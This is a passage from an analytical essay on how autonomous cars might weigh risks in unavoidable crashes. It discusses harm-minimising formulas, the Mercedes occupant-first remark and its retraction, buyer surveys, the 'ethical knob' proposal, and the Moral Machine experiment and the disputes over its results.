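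A different measure of severity could reverse the result for age. Suppose the software counts years of life lost, and the 20-year-old has 60 years left to live while the 70-year-old has 15. Even at three times the risk, the older person's expected loss is three-quarters of the younger one's (3 × 15 = 45, against 60), so the car would now hit the 70-year-old. The crash data are the same in both cases, so the choice depends entirely on how the developers defined severity.

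The 28% figure is also out of date for modern American cars. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, studied vehicles in which a driver and a front-seat passenger went through the same crash and at least one of them died. In vehicles from model years 1960 to 1999, a woman's risk of death was 19.9% higher than a man's. The gap was 6.3% for model years 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% for 2015 to 2020. The last figure has a margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so there may be no gap left. The gap was widest among young people, and women drivers over 65 had a lower risk than men of that age.

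The gap in injuries is larger. In January 2026 NHTSA reported that women had a 46% higher risk than men of moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes. It also found that the risk of injury and death rose with age in every type of crash except rollovers, which supports the direction of Evans's age figure if not its size. But *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, a study from IIHS, attributes much of the remaining difference between the sexes to their vehicles and crashes rather than their bodies. Software that used sex to predict injury would then partly be using it as a proxy for the type of car, which it could detect directly.

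A developer who used the 28% figure in 2014 would have overstated the gap in recent cars at least fourfold. All these studies cover people inside vehicles, so they provide little evidence of how sex or age affects a pedestrian's or cyclist's chances.

### Everyone's risk, before the crash

The best argument for the rule starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which person in a crash they will be. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) describe a version by the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller and compare it with an older argument by the economist John Harsanyi. If a situation has N positions and you have an equal chance of being in each, your expected risk is the average of the N risks. The rule that minimises the total risk also minimises this average, so it gives you the best chance of surviving. You can therefore accept the rule out of pure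 self-interest, without being a utilitarian.

In the three-path example, a person with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant has a risk of 13.3 per 1,000 on path A, 10.3 on path B and 9.3 on path C, so they should want the car to take path C and hit the wall. If cyclists wear helmets, the figure for path B falls to 8.7, and the same person should want the car to steer left. Even the cyclist would have agreed to this beforehand, so on this view a helmeted cyclist who is hit is unlucky under a rule that was good for everybody.

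The formula also has practical strengths. Goodall points out that it always recommends some action and that investigators can trace the calculation after a crash. It also accounts properly for unlikely outcomes. By contrast, a car with strict priorities that put avoiding other vehicles before avoiding objects might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing a vehicle when it could have braked and had a mild collision.

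The weak point is the assumption that everyone has an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant. Consider someone who never rides in an autonomous car and is equally likely to be the pedestrian or the cyclist. If cyclists wear helmets, this person's risk is 20 on path A, 12.5 on path B and 0 on path C, so they should always want the car to take path C and hit the wall. Someone who goes everywhere by robotaxi should want path A, which puts no risk on the occupant. The rule gives everyone their lowest risk only if they all use the roads in much the same way.

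Hübner and White also argue that the same reasoning would justify the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors pick a healthy person at random, kill them and use their organs to save two or more patients. Everyone would be more likely to receive an organ than to lose their life, so the scheme is in everyone's interest, yet almost everybody finds it monstrous. The usual explanation is that people have a stronger right not to be killed than to be rescued. Hübner and White would therefore let the car minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash, but forbid it to draw in anyone else.

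They leave open what "involved" means, and in the three-path example the definition determines which paths the car may take. If the uninvolved are those who would be unharmed without a swerve, the car must not steer at the cyclist, with or without a helmet. Taken literally, this also protects the occupant, who is in no danger if the car brakes in its lane, so only path A remains and the pedestrian bears the full 40. If the uninvolved are those who could reasonably expect to be safe from traffic, such as people in a roadside café, a cyclist in a traffic lane may not qualify, and the car could again steer at the cyclist because of the helmet.

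### Leaving out helmets, counting lives, drawing lots

An obvious fix is for the software to ignore protective gear. Goodall suggests that the helmet case may call for leaving some information out. If the car treats every cyclist as having a risk of 25, it always chooses the wall, so it never steers towards a cyclist for wearing a helmet. When the cyclist does wear one, choosing the wall leads to slightly more deaths, 28 per 1,000 crashes instead of 26.

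But the software still needs a figure for a cyclist's risk, probably an average. If more than 60% of cyclists wear helmets like this one, the average falls below 22 and the car steers at any cyclist, with or without a helmet. Cyclists without helmets would face a risk of 25, so the real total for hitting one of them would be 31, which is worse than hitting the wall. Ignoring helmets prevents a cyclist's own choice from making them the target, but other cyclists' choices still could.

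The developers could also count only lives and treat every death as equally severe. This would remove the need for the insurers' price list and avoid any dispute about whose death is worse. It also fits the German law that forbids such software to weigh people by personal features. However, most of Goodall's awkward results would remain, because a helmet, a safety rating or a frail body changes the probability of death, not its severity. The three-path example already counts only lives, and the helmet still affects the result.

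Choosing a path at random works better on this point. If the car picks one of the three paths at random, the cyclist's risk is 8.3 deaths per 1,000 crashes without a helmet and 6.7 with one, so the helmet makes the cyclist safer, as it should. The pedestrian's risk is 15 and the occupant's is 9.7. Without the helmet, the three risks total 33, five more than if the car always chose the wall. Lin finds a random choice troubling because it ignores any reasons for preferring one path. Here there is an obvious reason to avoid path A, which is much more dangerous overall.

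A compromise would be to draw lots only between paths with similar totals. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a similar rule for rescues, arguing that numbers matter but that the fairness of a coin toss can matter more, as when one group has 1,000,000 people and the other 1,000,001. For the helmeted cyclist, a coin toss between paths B and C would halve the cyclist's risk to 10 and raise the total only from 26 to 27. However, other road users could not predict what the car would do, and a court might struggle to accept that somebody died because of a random number.

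### Whether harms to different people add up

Some philosophers reject adding up harms across people. John Taurek, whose 1977 essay started much of this debate, would toss a coin to decide between saving five people and saving one. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* recounts that when told five deaths are worse than one, he asked for whom they are worse. Each of the five loses only one life. *Don't Count on Taurek* describes a related worry, that adding up harms to different people ignores that they are separate persons and treats them as mere objects. If a car damages five parked scooters instead of one, the loss is five times as great and the owners can replace them, but people are not interchangeable in this way.

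Derek Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, replied that numbers count because each person matters equally. Each additional person at risk has as strong a claim to be saved as anyone else, and a coin toss between saving one person and saving five gives the extra four claims no weight. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it applies well to a rule for a whole fleet.

Over 1,000 crashes where the car has three possible paths, choosing path A would kill 12 more people than choosing path C, and each of those 12 has as good a claim to protection as anyone else.

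Parfit's reply is less helpful in the case of the helmeted cyclist. The cyclist can agree that every life counts equally and still object that the software selected them because they wore a helmet. The reply also concerns the choice of whom to rescue, whereas a car that steers left endangers someone who was safe.

### A formula inside a set of rules

Goodall called the formula "primitive" and did not recommend using it alone. His 2014 paper proposed three phases. In the first, cars would minimise overall damage within rules that most people accept: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Where these rules do not settle the choice, the car would use an agreed safety score, perhaps starting from the values of life used to allocate organs for transplant. Such values can depend on expected years of life, so age could again affect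 the choice. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the car should "brake and evade".

The second phase would add machine learning. People would score real and simulated crashes without time pressure, and the system would learn from their scores, with the first set of rules still acting as limits. In the third phase, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language so that investigators could find and correct bad reasoning.

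The priority for vulnerable road users would settle the three-path example. Path C is the only one that endangers neither the pedestrian nor the cyclist, so the car would hit the wall whether or not the cyclist wears a helmet. The priority would not decide between the two motorcyclists, because it applies equally to both. Developers would still have to leave helmets out of the calculation or have the software choose at random.

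By 2016 Goodall was presenting the problem as risk management, in which a person's exposure should also depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they accepted the risk. He also suggested that the weight given to a risk should rise more steeply as death becomes more certain. This would not necessarily help the cyclist. If the software squares each person's risk before adding, path A scores 1,600, path C scores 784 and path B scores 651, so the car steers left even when the cyclist has no helmet. With a gentler curve, the software would still choose the wall.

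Goodall wanted the rules of the first phase to be public, partly because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to give extra weight to its own passengers' safety. He warned that people might discover such a bias in a complicated neural network only through long-term crash statistics.

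## Protecting the occupants first: the Mercedes statement and the buyers' surveys

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and active safety, said at the Paris motor show that an autonomous car should save the people inside it. Two years earlier, Goodall had warned that manufacturers had a commercial reason to favour their own passengers. Von Hugo seemed to be announcing company policy, but Mercedes-Benz soon disowned the remark. It remains a standard example of an occupant-first rule.

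Under such a rule, the car takes the path least dangerous for its occupants, and the risk to other people matters only in a tie. In the three-path example, the occupant's risk of death is 0 in 1,000 if the car brakes in its lane (path A), 1 if it steers left towards the cyclist (path B) and 28 if it hits the wall (path C). The car therefore brakes in its lane, which leaves the pedestrian with a 40 in 1,000 risk of death.

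### What Mercedes said and took back

*Save the driver, says Benz*, by the motoring journalist Michael Taylor (5 October 2016), gives the fullest account of the interview. Von Hugo argued that if all you know for certain is that you can prevent one death, that is your first priority. "Save the one in the car," he said. He reasoned that these situations are often complex, so if you sacrificed the car instead, you would not know what would happen afterwards to the people you meant to save. He also expected the question to matter less than people thought, because 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

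*Car and Driver* ran much the same quotations on 7 October, the date Motor Authority gives. Both publications said that Mercedes would program its future autonomous cars to put their occupants first, but that is the reporters' summary. In the words they quote, von Hugo was talking only about a case in which the car can be sure of saving just one person.

Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints a correction from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company at the time. Daimler said that neither programmers nor machines have the right to decide what a person's life is worth, that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that German law did not allow a decision for one person and against another. Mercedes also told Jalopnik that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, but did not specify which words in the statement. Morris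 (2016) added the denial to his *Fortune* report, *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, on 20 October, but the headline still contradicted it.

Daimler said that it was working to avoid dilemmas completely by making its cars drive cautiously, and that it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. It did not say what its cars would do in an unavoidable crash. Jalopnik's explanation is that either answer would look bad for a luxury brand. Promising to protect its customers would make it seem willing to run over people who are mostly poorer than they are, and promising to protect pedestrians would mean telling customers that their own car might kill them.

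The retraction has had less influence than the original remark. *All things equal* (2025), a study based on interviews with experts on autonomous vehicles, still reports that Mercedes has announced it would design its cars to put occupants first. Von Hugo still works on driver assistance at the company. *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system* (Baldwin, 2026) describes a drive with him through San Francisco in which the car moved over slightly for a pedestrian who seemed about to step out. Mercedes calls that system a co-driver and does not claim it is autonomous, so a person remains in charge and the company does not have to say whom the software would save.

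### The case for the occupants

One argument is that passengers are owed a special duty of protection because they have handed over the steering and brakes and cannot protect themselves, much as airline passengers depend on a pilot. People also expect human drivers to save themselves. One expert interviewed for *All things equal* thought that drivers are selfish by nature and that autonomous cars should behave the same way.

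*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explains that a driver who did not create the danger can often plead a state of necessity, even if saving their own life kills several pedestrians. But the defence usually requires the person claiming it to be in danger, which a programmer writing the software is not. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor doubt that any legal system would accept software written in advance to kill many people in order to save one. A special duty to protect passengers also has limits, since a taxi driver must look after the passenger but is not entitled to drive onto a crowded pavement to do so.

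Von Hugo's own argument was that the risk to occupants is better known than the risk to pedestrians. The number of people in the car is known, and its makers have crash-tested its seat belts and airbags. A pedestrian might jump clear, or be hit by another vehicle after the car has swerved. This uncertainty is a good reason to estimate the risks carefully, but a planner that works with expected harm already includes it in its probabilities. In the three-path example, hitting the wall leads to 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 crashes than braking in lane. Braking would be better only if the spared pedestrian still faced an extra risk of death of more than 12 in 1,000. That could happen on a fast road with heavy traffic, but the risk would have to be estimated each time, so it cannot justify a fixed priority for the occupant.

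The third argument concerns sales. If autonomous cars prevent most crashes, and people will buy them only if the cars protect them first, then an occupant-first rule could save the most lives overall, including pedestrians' lives. By the generous estimate given earlier, having every car hit the wall instead of braking in lane would prevent about 420 American deaths a year. About 42,000 people die on American roads each year. If a complete switch to autonomous cars prevented only half of those deaths, losing 2% of buyers would cancel the benefit of hitting the wall.

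### The case for everyone else

The occupant chose to travel by car and benefits from the trip, while the pedestrian gets nothing from it and did not agree to a rule that protects occupants first. Pedestrians do benefit when autonomous cars replace worse drivers, but they would benefit at least as much if the cars gave pedestrians' safety equal weight. According to a commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the first buyers will be rich, so the rule would let them buy safety at the expense of people in ordinary cars. Airbags also cost money, but they do not shift the danger onto other people.

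The rule also sets no limit on how many pedestrians the car may put at risk to protect its occupants. If ten pedestrians stood in the lane instead of one, each facing the same risk, the car would still brake in its lane, even though that would lead to 400 deaths per 1,000 crashes and hitting the wall would lead to 28.

It also doesn't always protect people who had nothing to do with the danger. Suppose a truck is following so closely that braking in lane gives the occupant a risk of 2 in 1,000, while steering left avoids the truck and leaves the occupant's risk at 1 in 1,000. The car now steers left. This happens to benefit the pedestrian, but it exposes the cyclist to a risk of 25 in 1,000 to reduce the occupant's by 1 in 1,000.

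When the car is empty, every path ranks equally on occupant safety, so the tie-break determines the choice, based only on the people outside. Robotaxis often drive empty, so their makers would still have to decide how to weigh those people against one another.

### What buyers told the researchers

The evidence for the sales argument comes mainly from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, *Science*, 2016). The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 American residents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. They dropped people who failed an easy question about the scene they had just read, typically about 10% of participants. Apart from the percentages, the results below are on a scale from 0 to 100 or are shares of 100 points.

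| Survey | People | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, rising with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, with a family member on board? | Median 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
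| 4 | 267 | How many points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car under such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without it |

In the fourth survey, participants gave a car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten many points for both morality and buying. They were less enthusiastic when the one person killed would be the passenger. So they were willing to buy a car that would minimize deaths, as long as it would not sacrifice them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others.

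Laws are the usual remedy for social dilemmas, but the last two surveys suggest that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths would be unpopular. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, average support for a legal requirement was probably between 33 and 46. Support was still higher for requiring software to make the sacrifice than for requiring human drivers to do so. The researchers concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

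I would be careful with the buying figures, because Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample and nobody in 2015 could buy such a car. The median for the passenger-protecting car in the third survey was only 50, so people were not keen on that one either. In the sixth survey, the car sold without the law might or might not have sacrificed its passenger, so the gap between 59 and 21 reflects both dislike of the law and dislike of being sacrificed.

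The scenarios were also extreme. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), whose researchers gave the third survey to language models, includes a version of the question in which you and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can kill all 20, or break through a barrier into the river and kill you both. By contrast, hitting the wall in the three-path example gives the occupant a 2.8% risk of death. People who refuse to buy a car that would certainly kill them in such a situation might accept one that sometimes exposed them to a risk of that size.

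### Later surveys

A representative German survey supports that guess. The researcher Sebastian Krügel had participants use interactive pictures of traffic to choose how an autonomous car divided risk between road users, instead of choosing who died. They were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others, which suggests that the social dilemma is milder when outcomes are uncertain.

Drivers can also be more willing to put themselves at risk than the 2015 surveys imply. The AA's *Who lives, who dies?* (2019) reports a poll of 21,039 members of the British motoring organisation, who imagined riding alone in an autonomous car when two children run into the road. Of these, 59% wanted the car to swerve into the back of a parked lorry, 4% wanted it to hit the children, 2% preferred that it hit an elderly couple on the pavement, and 34% would not say. Slightly fewer, 54%, chose the lorry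 when the passenger was a stranger. But members were not asked whether they would buy a car that did this, and it is easy to choose self-sacrifice in a questionnaire, especially when the alternative is hitting two children.

Studies of which autonomous cars people would buy have found different preferences in different countries. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) cites a Chinese study by Liu and Liu, in which participants were more willing to use, and to pay extra for, a car that protects its passengers. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). In Britain, 46% preferred to buy a car that saves the most lives and 23% one that saves its occupants. In Japan, 57% preferred a car that saves pedestrians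 and 16% one that saves its occupants.

These preferences changed when Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to imagine a young relative. When the relative would often ride in the car, the share choosing to save occupants rose to 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan. When the relative would often be walking, 50% of British and 74% of Japanese participants chose to save pedestrians. Many people seem to want a car that protects their relatives, whether those relatives are riding in it or walking.

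The same study weakens the sales argument. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy an autonomous car, first with no rule specified and then with one rule imposed on every car.

| Rule for all cars | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

An occupant-first law would put off British buyers as much as a law to save the most lives, and in Japan a law to protect pedestrians would put off the fewest buyers. If these answers predict sales, a manufacturer can't claim that only an occupant-first car will sell. But they may not, since the samples were small and people often don't do what they intend. The comparison with "none specified" is also weak, because participants answered that question before the researchers described the crash rules, and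 thinking about fatal crashes may put people off any car.

Recent work has added more on the moral question than on what people would buy. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 34 people in which participants preferred to sacrifice the car's passengers rather than pedestrians. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) treats buyers' reluctance as established and proposes that machines should choose between their options at random, so that nobody has to buy a machine that is certain to sacrifice them.

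### Letting the passenger decide: the tunnel and the knob

If buyers disagree about whom the car should protect, perhaps each buyer should choose. The philosopher Jason Millar made this case in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) with what he calls the tunnel problem. You are travelling in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

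Millar thinks this question has no correct answer that a designer could apply to everyone. For the person in the car it is an end-of-life decision, and in medicine patients make those decisions themselves. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should try to restart their heart. A doctor who imposed an answer would be paternalistic, and Millar argues that a designer who imposes one on a passenger is too. A very old passenger might always choose to die for a child, while most people might choose not to swerve. He wants designers to seek consent only for decisions that are serious enough, as doctors do.

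The analogy with a patient who refuses chemotherapy covers only half of the problem. The patient is deciding about their own life, and respect for personal choice is likewise a strong reason to let passengers sacrifice themselves. But it doesn't give a passenger the authority to sacrifice the child, who has had no chance to consent, by telling the car not to swerve.

Contissa and colleagues turned the idea into a design called the ethical knob, which the passenger sets before the trip. The altruistic setting always saves the people outside the car, the egoistic setting always saves its passengers, and the impartial setting minimises the number of deaths. The main legal advantage is that the choice is made by someone whose own life is at stake, so the defence of necessity that fails for a programmer might work for the passenger. I doubt this, because the defence requires a present danger and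 the passenger would set the knob before there was any. Contissa and colleagues accept that the passenger might still have to pay damages, and they expect insurers to charge more for an egoistic setting.

For uncertain outcomes, a sliding scale replaces the three positions. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. In the paper's example, the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the stranger's is 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the stranger. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the stranger's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit the stranger, although a car that weighted both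 lives equally would still swerve.

Applied to the three-path example, adding up the weighted risks on each path, the knob behaves oddly.

| Value of the occupant's life compared with a stranger's | Path chosen | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 times | C: into the wall | Occupant, 28 |
| 1.1 to 10 times | B: steer left | Cyclist, 25 |
| More than 10 times | A: brake in lane | Pedestrian, 40 |

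A passenger who values their own life at twice a stranger's probably does not feel like a bad person, but this setting steers the car at the cyclist, who was in no danger. Few people choosing a setting would foresee that the car avoids the cyclist only if they give their own life little or no extra weight, or value it at more than ten times a stranger's.

Contissa and colleagues also worry about the far end of the scale. If a passenger values their own life at 99 times a stranger's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. They would let regulators or courts set a maximum, and would hold the manufacturer liable as well if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

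### One setting for everybody

Gogoll and Müller argue that people should not be able to choose their own car's ethics setting. They think a single mandatory setting that minimises harm would be in everyone's interest, including that of people who would choose a selfish setting if they could.

The lecture slides *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarise a paper's example in which everyone faces a greater risk when each car protects its own occupants. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. If the cars follow a harm-minimising rule in a dilemma between them, the person travelling alone always dies, so each person's risk of death is one in three. If each car protects its own occupants and both are equally likely to come off worse, an average of 1.5 people die, and each person's risk rises to one in two.

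People would still choose the selfish setting, because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Johanna and Ben each go through the three-path crash twice, once as the occupant of their own car and once as the pedestrian in front of the other's. A harm-minimising car hits the wall, and a selfish car brakes in its lane. The table adds up each person's risk of death per 1,000 over the two crashes, with Johanna's first.

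| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises harm** | 28, 28 | 68, 0 |
| **Johanna's car protects Johanna** | 0, 68 | 40, 40 |

If Ben's car minimises harm, Johanna can cut her risk from 28 to 0 by choosing the selfish setting. If Ben's car is selfish, she can cut it from 68 to 40. She therefore chooses the selfish setting either way. Ben reasons the same way, so both end up with a risk of 40 instead of 28. Neither can fix this alone, so according to this argument, a law that takes the choice away from both makes both safer.

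This is a better argument against the knob than complaining that people are selfish, but like Gogoll and Müller's earlier argument, it depends on people using the roads in similar ways. With these figures, anyone who is the occupant in more than 59% of their crashes does better when every car protects its occupants first.

Takaguchi and colleagues agree that saving the most lives is a reasonable aim but want to let buyers choose the rule at first. In Britain, 23% of participants were unwilling to buy a car under any of the three rules, so about 77% might buy one if they could choose the rule, compared with at most 47% if a single rule were imposed. Once autonomous cars had replaced most others, governments could make one rule compulsory. This plan would get safer cars onto the road sooner, but millions of owners would later lose the protection they had chosen.

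*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues that cars should have none. If a car without a setting just brakes in its lane, it does the same thing in the three-path example as an occupant-first car.

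## Asking the public: the Moral Machine experiment

A single crash rule for every car would affect everyone on the road, including people who never buy or ride in an autonomous car. Surveys of buyers cannot show what those people would accept. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom an autonomous car should kill. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions.

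Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the results in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment*. They argued that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve such dilemmas, the ethicists' work would be useless if the public disliked the answer and refused to use the cars.

### How the website worked

In each dilemma, an autonomous car's brakes suddenly fail, and the car can either stay on course or swerve. Either way, it kills one group of characters and spares another, with one to five in each group. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that they could take their time.

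The site had 20 characters, including doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a baby in a stroller, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six features (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each, and the other was completely random. Every dilemma varied three more features at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

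The random variation let the researchers measure each of the nine preferences separately, using a method called conjoint analysis. To test age, for instance, the site paired each younger character with an older one of the same sex, so the two groups were equal in size and had the same mix of men and women. Over millions of decisions, the younger group was in the car's path about as often as the older group, and crossed illegally about as often, so these features cancelled out. The researchers then subtracted the probability that visitors spared the older group from the probability that they spared the younger one.

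In dilemmas where either a younger or an older group had to die, visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25% of the time, a difference of 0.49 in probability.

### What visitors preferred

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list all nine effects in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. An effect of 0 means no preference, and an effect of 1 means that visitors always spared the first group.

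| Preference | Effect |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 |
| High over low social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Visitors leaned slightly towards saving pedestrians over occupants and hardly minded whether the car swerved, so their answers gave little support to rules that protect the occupants first or always brake in lane. They cared much more about how many people died and how old they were.

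Participants spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared criminals less often than dogs. The figure for social status compares only a homeless person with male and female executives. The test of whether people prefer to save more lives compared a group with an identical group plus extra characters, and those extras could include a dog or a criminal.

### Who answered

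Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country. Among those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by sex, age, income and education. The preferences kept the same direction and order, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. Men and women both preferred to spare women, and older and younger visitors both preferred to spare the young.

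This is reassuring about sex and age, but reweighting can't correct for everything that made people visit the site. Someone who was offended by having to choose between a homeless person and an executive could close the page. The people who stayed may have been more willing to rank lives than their neighbours of the same age and education.

The researchers also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They scored each country on each of the nine preferences and grouped the countries with the most similar scores, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

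The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing people over pets. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, notes in *Enter Technico* that no African cluster appeared because too few people in Africa took part.

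Comparing standardised scores makes these differences look larger than they are. The scores measure how far each country is from the average relative to the spread between countries, so a small gap can stand out if most countries are close together. Countries differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. In nearly every country, for example, participants preferred to spare women over men.

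Some of the variation is related to social conditions. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare executives over homeless people, and visitors from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave participants no option to treat people equally. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this omission had created some of the preferences the experiment found. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they tested the idea on 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, using samples that roughly matched each country's population.

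Participants considered one feature at a time. When the feature was age, half of them had to choose between a car that kills elderly people to save children and one that kills children to save elderly people. The others could also choose a car that treats both groups equally.

When people had to choose, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 96.1% saving children over elderly people and 87.7% saving women over men. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, and 97.9% wanted equal treatment for men and women.

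The third answer was attractive partly because it didn't mention killing anyone. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Support for equal treatment by age fell to 61.1%, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. The exception was obedience to the law, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

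Hölzer reports that support for saving high-status people dropped from 79.7% to 12.7% when equal treatment was an option. The lower figure probably comes from the second study, which had no forced-choice group. If so, the comparison mixes two samples and two wordings, but those differences can hardly explain such a large drop.

A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions were based only on the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's were also based on age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

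### The disputed figures on saving more lives

In their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in the second study wanted cars to save the larger group and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. In a review of the book, Hölzer argues that the paper's supplement gives the figures the other way round. If he were right, most participants' view would be close to that of Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide between saving five people and saving one.

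The book's reading is almost certainly correct. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair take the same figures from the supplement's tables and report that, in the first study, 60.0% wanted cars to save more lives and 39.7% wanted equal treatment. Two of them wrote the book, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but the original paper supports them too. It describes the question about obeying the law as the only substantial departure from the first study, and a fall in support for saving more lives from 60.0% to 17.9% would have been a much larger departure.

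The Moral Machine team's published reply supports the same conclusion. The team says that the second wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% is within that range, while Hölzer's reading would require a rise of about 42 points. The team also says that equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save many or few, although this fits only the first study.

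Most people therefore seem to want a car to consider how many lives are at stake but ignore personal features such as age and gender. The majority who want it to ignore age is much smaller than the majority who want it to ignore gender.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In their reply, Awad and colleagues (2020) objected that the third answer, treating children and elderly people equally, sounds kind but could also be described as killing them indiscriminately. They also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could move after their 13 dilemmas to show their preferences, for example between a baby and an elderly person. The midpoint of each slider meant treating both equally.

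More than 585,000 people used the sliders. Their most common answer was equality for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course, but not for species, numbers, age or obeying the law. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the original results only on social status, where visitors had favoured executives in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

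These data are weaker than the number of people suggests, because each slider started at a preference estimated from the choices the visitor had just made. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may not want to contradict themselves. Somebody who had repeatedly spared children would have had to drag the age slider to the middle to say that age should not matter.

The reply also argued that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when answering, and that the age effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. That would be true if nearly everyone had ignored age, but the published effect is an average, and a minority can produce most of it. Suppose 61.1% of visitors ignored age and everyone else always spared the younger group. The first group's choices would cancel out, and the second group's would produce an effect of 0.39, not far below the 0.49 in the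 Moral Machine.

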